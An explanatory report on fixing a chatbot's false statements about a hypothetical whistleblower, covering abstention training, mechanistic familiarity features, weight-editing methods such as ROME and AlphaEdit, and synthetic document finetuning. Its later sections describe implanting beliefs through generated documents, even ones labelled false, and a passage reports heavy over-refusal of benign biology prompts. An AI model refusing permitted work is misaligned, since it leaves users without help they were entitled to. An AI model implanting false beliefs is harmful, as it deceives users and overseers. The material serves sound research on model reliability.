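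Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how each stage of training affects abstention. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and they ran it on Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Training on example answers and then on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but not for questions that left out a necessary detail. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in those steps. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini also reasons before answering but still abstained on half of SimpleQA, so the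 reward is a more likely cause of the decline than reasoning itself.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can abstain selectively only if its activations differ depending on whether it has information about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits them into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost exclusively for known subjects, and others for unknown ones. One of the components for unknown subjects was active for the misspelled name "Michael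 Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these components while the chat version was answering. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name component led it to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The components came from the version before chat training, which suggests that training a model to decline builds on an existing familiarity signal.

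*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its familiarity with a name to either answer or decline. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name is familiar enough to suppress the group. The name "Michael Batkin" is unfamiliar, so the group stays active and the model apologizes that it can't say which sport he plays.

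This mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated the familiarity features even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer. The account is incomplete, because the researchers had to make changes much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

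The Karpathy error is close to Veldt's situation. Press coverage of the trials could make her name familiar to the model without teaching it her role. Her name would then suppress the default to decline, and the model would supply the most likely role for someone in a bribery case. She might be safer if the model had never come across her, because the default would then stay in place.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested how well training can prevent this type of error. They gave two small models 12,293 factual prompts each and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it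 drew on something the model had learned about the subject. One such error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he has lived. Associated errors made up 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the most viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1% of its answers about the least viewed.

They then trained a model to decline questions it had answered wrongly and to keep its correct answers. In testing, it declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated errors. When trained on unassociated errors alone, it declined just 28% of the questions that had produced associated ones. The activations behind an associated error are much like those behind a correct answer, so the model has little basis for telling them apart. If the model calls Veldt a convict because it links her name with the bribery case, general abstention training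 will probably not stop it from making that claim.

An operator can get around this by including questions about Veldt herself in the training examples. The model then only needs to recognize her name, not detect what it doesn't know. This works like a blocklist entry stored in the weights, whereas unlearning would try to remove the influence of whatever the model learned about her.

### New topics, wordings and languages

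The most encouraging evidence for transfer comes from Wei and colleagues, who trained models on one collection of factual questions and tested them on three others. On one of these, a set of real search queries, Llama3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its correct answers stayed at about 44%. Averaged over all four collections, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its correct answers only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar drop in wrong answers but lost more correct ones, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. All the questions were short and factual, so the results don't show whether a model would also hold back when it writes a biography or advises an employer.

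Wei and colleagues also tried questions that offer candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", because models tend to guess on them. Reinforcement learning with the three-way reward reduced wrong answers on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, but after R-tuning 43.7% of answers were wrong. "Was Veldt convicted or acquitted?" is a question of this kind, and both answers are wrong if she was never charged.

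Leaving an instruction out of the prompt can undo the training. In an experiment for *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer, and half did not. When the researchers left the instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Training on both kinds of prompt may have taught the model to abstain only when instructed to. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, and Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention. But that protects Veldt only in apps whose system prompt includes the instruction. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), earlier studies also found that abstention training generalizes poorly across subject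 areas and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

There is less evidence on differences between languages, and it is mostly indirect. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, most models rarely abstained. A prompt designed to make them aware of the issue sharply increased abstention in every model. However, Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost no Greek in its pretraining data, did much better in English than in the other two languages. The models built to be multilingual identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. Extra training in a particular language increased both correct and mistaken abstentions.

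The signals underlying abstention may transfer between languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that a simple shift of the activations carries the distinction between what a model knows and doesn't know from one language to another, without further training. But a model that has this signal may not act on it. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model's representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from its tendency to abstain. An operator who has trained a model to abstain about Veldt in English should therefore also ask about her in the language of the original news coverage.

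### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines every question gives no false answers, so a fall in false answers means little without a count of the correct answers lost. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, a model trained with R-tuning on factual questions declined 91.3% of school math problems and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before the training. With the three-way reward, the model declined 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly.

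The size of the reward for abstaining controls much of this tradeoff, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found across several models and datasets. Wei and colleagues tried three values with a model that could read retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
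| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 prevented 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 6.1 correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for questions about criminal records but not for questions about capital cities, so an operator might reasonably use the higher reward only for claims about named people.

Training can also make a model abstain more and more until it stops answering. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens when the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are fixed. Early on, when most answers are wrong, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering, so it quickly becomes more common. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*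 (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Their scoring rule may be sound for grading a finished model but still cause this collapse when used as a training reward. The collapse does not always happen, since the models that Wei and colleagues trained kept answering.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains the model to state its confidence with each answer, so it doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining. The reward combines correctness with a penalty based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. Stated confidence is useful for a weather forecast or a date, but "Nora Veldt was convicted of bribery (confidence 30%)" is still an accusation.

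Refusals based on a rule can extend well beyond the requests they are meant to block. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured this with prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at the 12 benign prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the prompts, including the more sensitive ones, and DeepSeek R1 refused none. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% to 86.7% when the researchers framed the same prompts differently, so a rate measured with one style of prompt can be badly misleading. Biology is a special case, and these rates do not predict how often a model would refuse to discuss people.

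Refusals and abstentions also overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one unanswerable prompt, such as a question about an invented person, one that broke a safety or privacy rule, and two harmless counterparts that the model should answer. For both abstentions and refusals, they computed the average change in activations from the harmless prompt to the one the model declined. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these changes pointed in similar directions, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. The two changes differed mainly in the later layers. A probe trained to recognize refusals also recognized abstentions with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions recognized refusals with only 58–63% accuracy,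 where chance is 50%.

Teaching a model to refuse questions about Veldt on principle would plausibly also make it abstain more on questions it can answer, though Son and colleagues compared activations and did not test this directly. They did find that models that learned safety refusals first and abstention second lost a good deal of general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order largely preserved both. Before release, an operator should check that the model still answers questions about other whistleblowers and about officials whom a court did convict.

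## Editing a single fact in the weights

A model that has learned to decline questions about Nora Veldt still can't tell users that she exposed the bribery. Knowledge editing is meant to add that fact by changing a small part of the weights.

Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is Nora Veldt, the relation is her role in the port authority case, and the edit replaces the object "convicted official" with "whistleblower". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact that the model already encodes from injecting one that it lacks. If the chatbot was only guessing about Veldt, the operator is injecting a fact. Both require access to the weights, so a company that builds its product on another developer's API can't use this remedy.

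### Where the model looks up a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the part of a model that recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 prompts in three ways. In a normal run, the model gave the correct next word an average probability of 27.0%. When they added random noise to the subject's name, the probability fell to 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored the activations at one layer and one word to their normal values. If the probability of the correct word rose again, the restored activations carried information needed to recall the fact.

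Restoring a single point in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered more than a third of the lost probability on average. The effect depended mostly on the MLP, a component that processes each token separately, and much less on attention, which moves information between tokens.

An MLP first turns the activations at the end of the name "Nora Veldt" into a list of numbers, the key k. It then multiplies the key by a matrix W to get a second list, the value v = Wk, and adds the value to the activations that later layers read. On this view, W stores what the model associates with Nora Veldt as the value it produces from her key. One matrix can hold many such key-value pairs because keys that point in very different directions hardly affect each other.

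### Deriving the ROME update

Meng and colleagues based an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this view. It replaces W in one layer with a matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value for one key and changes the other key-value pairs as little as possible.

The method needs a key k∗ for Veldt and a value v∗ for the new fact. It gets k∗ by putting about 50 short random texts in front of her name, running each through the model and averaging the keys at the last token of the name. It finds v∗ by searching for the output that would make the model complete "Nora Veldt's role in the bribery case was" with "whistleblower". The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "Nora Veldt is a", so that the model's other associations with her stay roughly the same.

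The update itself follows from least squares. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. Assume that training has made W the matrix with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ means transposed. The new matrix should minimize the same error but must also satisfy Ŵk∗ = v∗. This condition adds one term, which contains an unknown vector L (a Lagrange multiplier):

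ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse C⁻¹ gives the update:

Ŵ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

To find L, multiply both sides by k∗ and replace Ŵk∗ with v∗:

L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the gap between the value the operator wants and the value the layer now returns. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the layer's output for Veldt's key changes by exactly that gap. C describes which directions are common among the stored keys. No one has a full list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

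The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output moves by the gap v∗ − Wk∗ multiplied by

(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

This share is 1 for Veldt's own key and 0 for a key with no overlap, as C measures it.

### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer returns Wk∗ = (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so L is also (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

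| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), Veldt | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6), overlaps Veldt's key by 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 80% |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

The middle row could be a paraphrase, such as a question that calls her "N. Veldt, formerly of the port authority", and the operator would then want it to receive the whole shift. It could also be about Nora Feldt, an unrelated official who really was convicted, and the operator would then want no shift. The row receives 80% of the shift in both cases, because the update depends only on the key.

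A different C changes the share of the shift that the overlapping key receives, but the problem remains because the paraphrase and the namesake still receive the same amount. For example, if C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, meaning that keys in ordinary text tend to mix the two directions, the overlapping key receives 50% of the shift (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6). An 80% shift in the value doesn't mean an 80% chance of the new answer, since later layers process the value further and may switch abruptly from one answer to the other.

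The example also suggests that an edit may not reach questions that leave out Veldt's name. A question about "the official who reported the bribes" may produce a key that has little overlap with the one used in the edit. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Teaching the model that Veldt reported the bribery doesn't teach it to answer "Veldt" when someone asks who reported it, so that requires a second edit.

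Within these limits, ROME did well in its first tests. Meng and colleagues built a test set of false statements called CounterFact, so that a model can't pass by giving an answer it learned in training. After single edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the original answer was more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing and 10.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements.

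An edit can also introduce new falsehoods. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible claims with no basis in evidence. A chatbot edited to say that Veldt was a whistleblower could likewise make up the newspaper she went to.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

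ROME edits one fact at a time, but an operator may have thousands of complaints. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts in one calculation. Put the new keys in the columns of K₁ and the values they should return in V₁. The change to the matrix is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R holds the gaps for all the new facts, and C₀ is an estimate of C multiplied by a weight the operator chooses. A larger weight protects the old pairs better but stores the new facts less exactly. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods' objectives is that ROME forces the new fact to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the error. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT gives Veldt's key 50% of the shift and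 the overlapping key 40%.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J. It works upward and recalculates the keys after each layer, because editing one layer changes the input to the next. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model got 96.7% of them right, and 89.7% when they reworded the prompts. After 10,000 ROME edits in sequence, it got 21.0% right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

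AlphaEdit gives the old facts firmer protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, compute the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which those keys have almost no extent, known as their null space. A matrix P then removes every other direction from the update. If K₀ holds the 100,000 keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer should return exactly the same output as before the edit for every protected key. In practice the protection is approximate, because hardly any direction is completely empty. Fang and colleagues count a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys extend in that direction, is at most 0.01. Another term in the calculation protects the facts written by earlier edits.

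If Nora Feldt's key, (0.8, 0.6), is on the protected list, the update can only use the direction (0.6, −0.8). Ignoring a term that limits the size of the update, AlphaEdit can still give Veldt's key the full shift and Feldt's none, but the change to the matrix has to be two-thirds larger than ROME's. A paraphrase about Veldt with the same key as Feldt would also get no shift. AlphaEdit protects the keys on the list, but the operator can't be sure that the list includes everyone who resembles Veldt.

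This may be why editing still damages unrelated facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of CounterFact cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the original answer was still more probable in 67.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% in the unedited model.

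### Testing edits under realistic conditions

Researchers usually judge an edit by four criteria. Some papers use "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality.

| Criterion | Meaning | A test for Veldt |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer to the question used in the edit | "What was Nora Veldt's role in the bribery case?" |
| Generalization | It also gives the new answer when the wording changes | "Why was Nora Veldt in the news?" |
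| Locality | Its answers to unrelated questions stay the same | "When did the port open?" |
| Portability | It uses the new fact in reasoning | "Is Nora Veldt's record a reason not to hire her?" |

Editing methods had scored about 96% for reliability, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, doubted that this would hold in ordinary use. They assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and used editing to correct a model's wrong answers, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model. On average, six editing methods corrected only 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's errors. ROME corrected 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, 61.1%. GRACE, which keeps new facts in a separate module and leaves the original weights unchanged, corrected 1.2%.

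The new questions were only a small part of the reason. When tested the earlier way, the same methods averaged 95.6% on QAEdit across three models. Yang and colleagues then changed the test one element at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8b. WISE is another method that stores new facts in an added module.

| Test, with each change added to the ones above | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
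| Earlier style of test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Put ordinary instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Have the model continue from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Give no credit for partly correct answers | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The test in the third row doesn't use teacher forcing, so the model has to continue from its own words, as a deployed chatbot does. With teacher forcing, the earlier tests gave the model the correct word after each prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. If the answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model began with "Albert", those tests supplied "Wilhelm" and asked for the next word.

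The last row makes the most difference for ROME and WISE. The earlier tests cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, so they ignored anything the model wrote after that. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". A test of this kind would pass a chatbot that wrote "Nora Veldt reported the bribery and was later convicted of it" if it cut off the answer after "bribery".

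The lower scores may slightly understate how well the edits worked, because some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over, which is a writing defect rather than a false claim. Yang and colleagues also used another language model to grade the answers, though they checked its grades against human judgments. But users read the whole answer, so the lower scores are the better guide for an operator.

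The choice of scoring can change which method looks best. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared MEMIT with three alternatives on CounterFact, using GPT-J. MEMIT came first, with 86.6%, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but third, with 46.2%, when the model had to write the answer. The two methods that beat it placed the new facts in the prompt.

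Searching the written answer for the right words can count a wrong answer as correct. In one of their examples, the edited model was supposed to say that the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in Rome. It wrote about his career in parliament and later gave Rome as his birthplace, which the software counted as correct. For Veldt, a search for "reported the bribery" would also accept "Veldt's colleague reported the bribery", so someone should read the answers.

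### Damage from successive edits

Complaints arrive one after another, so each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. Suppose each edit also applies 1% of its intended shift to an unrelated key. After 1,000 edits, these small shifts add up to ten full shifts if they all point the same way, or about a third of one (0.01 × √1,000) if their directions are random.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an early study, found that as edits to GPT-J accumulated, both ROME and MEMIT steadily damaged facts about similar subjects, and the model forgot earlier edits. It forgot almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

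When Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with their stricter test, the average success rate after 1,000 successive edits was about 10%. None of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly after editing with ROME or MEMIT, while the average with FT-M was 40.5%. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged, but only about 2% of the edited answers were correct. MEMIT performed best when it inserted all the facts in one batch, though no method reached 30% in these batch tests with 1,000 facts. An operator who uses MEMIT should therefore keep a copy of the original weights and apply the full list of corrections to it each time, instead of adding each new correction to an already edited model.

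Newer methods stay stable over more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two editors that remained stable over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made in 200 rounds. Both editors rescale the inputs to each update by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Performance collapsed without this step. The complete editors made later edits more successfully when they had already made earlier ones, because the running statistics had become more accurate.

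Ma and colleagues prove that this rescaling keeps updates limited in size and makes them interfere with each other less and less, assuming that all edits come from the same distribution and that the statistics drift more slowly over time. Complaints about people, companies and medical doses in several languages may not meet the first condition. Their method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and a more thorough form of rescaling. The evaluation uses the usual criteria of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so stability over 20,000 edits does not show that the model draws the right conclusions from the edited facts.

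Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, independently reran AlphaEdit's published code on Llama3-8B, GPT2-XL and GPT-J and got nearly the same main results. On Llama3-8B, for example, they measured 99.3% efficacy after 2,000 edits, compared with the original 98.9%. They couldn't reproduce the published scores for fluency or for how well longer texts fit the new fact.

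Suresh and Hariharan then tested conditions that Fang and colleagues had not. Performance held through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Results were uneven on newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to differences in architecture. Large numbers of edits also reduced general ability and changed which requests the models refused. An operator who has trained a model to refuse certain questions would need to retest those refusals after editing.

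AlphaEdit's 99% and the 10% that Yang and colleagues found measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. AlphaEdit's CounterFact score counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the reproduction used the same rule. Yang and colleagues required a correct written answer and did not test AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit would probably do better than MEMIT on their test too, but a score near 99% seems unlikely.

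### Ripple effects

If Veldt reported the bribery, she belongs on a list of whistleblowers, not convicted officials, and her record is no reason to reject a job application. Cohen and colleagues call these further changes the ripple effects of an edit. Their test set, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits with questions about facts up to two steps away. Some questions check whether the model draws logical conclusions from the new fact, combines it with other facts or applies it to another name for the same person. Others check whether the model preserves facts that the edit should not affect. For instance, changing the answer about a singer's brother should not change the answer about the singer's mother.

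In 2023 tests on five models, three editing methods often changed the chosen fact without changing the facts that follow from it. Larger models did better. Edits to well-known subjects produced more logical errors, perhaps because more facts depend on those subjects. Placing the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods for editing the weights.

Another test set from the same year, *MQuAKE* (2023), uses questions that require chaining several facts. An editor might teach a model that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister and then ask for the name of the prime minister's spouse. After edits reflecting real changes of this kind, GPT-J recalled the edited facts almost perfectly with every method except fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the multi-fact questions fell sharply. Accuracy fell further with more simultaneous edits and rose substantially when the model wrote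 out the intermediate steps.

The key-value view offers a plausible explanation. ROME changes what one layer returns when Veldt's name passes through it. If a user asks whether the former head of procurement has a criminal record, the model may not identify her as Veldt until a later layer, too late to use the edit. Once the model has written "The former head of procurement was Nora Veldt", her name is in the text and passes through the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases in GPT-J, with 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second. It also tests each step on its own to help show where the reasoning fails. An operator can run the same tests for Veldt.

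*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted changes were even more common than missed ones. It tested five editors on GPT-J with questions from RippleEdits. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but they also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit made 66.8% of the right changes and had the highest rate of unwanted ones, at 71.2%.

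These rates look far worse than the locality scores in other tests, probably because the questions are closer to the edit. QAEdit checks locality with unrelated questions, such as when London's clock tower was built. In RippleEdits, many of the facts that should survive are about the edited subject. ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so a question about Veldt's nationality produces nearly the same key as one about her role in the bribery case and receives nearly the whole shift. Whether her nationality survives depends on how well the new value preserves it.

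Huang and colleagues also found that unwanted changes were more common when the protected facts' keys lay close to the edited key or to each other. This fits the two-dimensional example, though they present it as a correlation. Their method, JNO, computes the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together and limits spillover onto protected keys. It improved RippleEdits scores by at least 7.0% in tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GPT-J and Llama 3. It also skips edits that look too risky, so the operator would need another remedy for those complaints.

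A single overall score on RippleEdits can mislead. When Pohl and colleagues had GPT-J write its answers, the unedited model scored 54.3%, higher than all four editing methods, including MEMIT at 47.5%. The unedited model keeps all its old facts, so it answers many of the questions correctly. An operator should keep separate counts of the consequences that changed and the facts that stayed the same.

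The best recent results on multi-step questions come from a method that keeps the corrected facts outside the weights. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason from corrections supplied with each question. Software fetches the closest match from a separate store, so the method is closer to retrieval grounding than to editing. With 20,000 to 30,000 corrections, it scored 89% on reworded questions. It also outperformed the established editors on multi-step questions in tests on Llama3-8B, Falcon3-10B and Qwen3-14B. Part of the training data came from *MQuAKE*, which was also one of the tests, so some of the advantage may reflect familiarity with its format.

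### What else should change?

Even with a perfect editing tool, a developer would need to know which other answers to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that a single new fact often doesn't determine this. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be one of many, with little reason to prefer any of them. Philosophers who study belief revision have not agreed on a general rule for such cases.

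Denials are especially open-ended. "Nora Veldt was not convicted of bribery" could mean that a court acquitted her, that prosecutors dropped the charges or that no one ever suspected her. An edit containing only this denial doesn't specify which is true, and the first two are still damaging. "Nora Veldt reported the bribery and was never charged" rules out those two, but doesn't establish whether she kept her job or testified in court. Hase and colleagues add that an edit usually comes without a source or any surrounding evidence, which a person would use to work out what else follows.

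This argument could be a reason to discount some of the poor scores on ripple effects. Many of the edits in RippleEdits are deliberately false. In one, Bill Gates is married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, and it is hard to say what else would be true if he were. A true correction about Veldt should conflict less with what else a model has learned.

It is sometimes unclear what else should change when a fact is edited, but editing methods also do badly when the right consequences are known. Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on sentences generated from a database. They then calculated what an ideal reasoner, following the rules of probability, would conclude from the same sentences after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones.

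The operator can settle part of the uncertainty about Veldt by asking her what happened, checking her answers against the court records and writing down each consequence that matters, including the advice to employers. The operator could then insert these facts in one batch and test each one in a written answer. But many of them would share the key for her name, so the batch has to change several facts about her without changing the model's other facts about her.

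## Retraining on documents that assert the truth

An operator can put the facts about Nora Veldt into ordinary prose instead of inserting them as edits. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of documents stating that she reported the bribery, and the operator trains the chatbot on them.

### From one account to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the chosen claim is true, with the background, evidence and consequences. For Veldt, it would cover what she noticed, whom she told, what the court found and why her record is no reason to reject a job application. This partly answers the objection from Hase and colleagues that a single new fact leaves its consequences open, because the consequences are written into the universe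 context.

A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and then critiques and revises each one. The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

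The last step is training. As in pretraining, it reduces

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability the model gave it, and *m*ₜ is 0 for the tag and 1 for all other text. Training on a document that reads "The inquiry began after Nora Veldt reported" makes "reported" more probable after the words that precede it. Other documents do the same in other contexts. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

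### Why variety and consistency matter

To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's answers about indirect consequences. Paraphrases might therefore be enough to correct a model's answer to "Who is Nora Veldt?" but not its advice to an employer.

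The researchers tested consistency by starting with poor documents, which contradicted the universe context in places, stated the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Citing real institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

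In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured the effect of contradictory training text. They trained four small Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-established facts and varied the share of false statements. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% when 50% were false, and over 55% when 90% or more were false. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the models mostly replaced right answers with false ones and did not become less decisive. These models started out giving the right answers, whereas a repair would start with a model that gives wrong ones. If the pattern is similar, a few mistakes in the documents about Veldt would do limited damage, but a corpus with frequent contradictions would not work well.

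Labeling a document as false does little to stop a model trained on it from believing it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The model could recognize the warning when asked about it, but training on the documents still implanted all but the least plausible claims. A longer notice that pointed out the false parts was no more effective. The model did not come to believe a claim when it was trained on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true.

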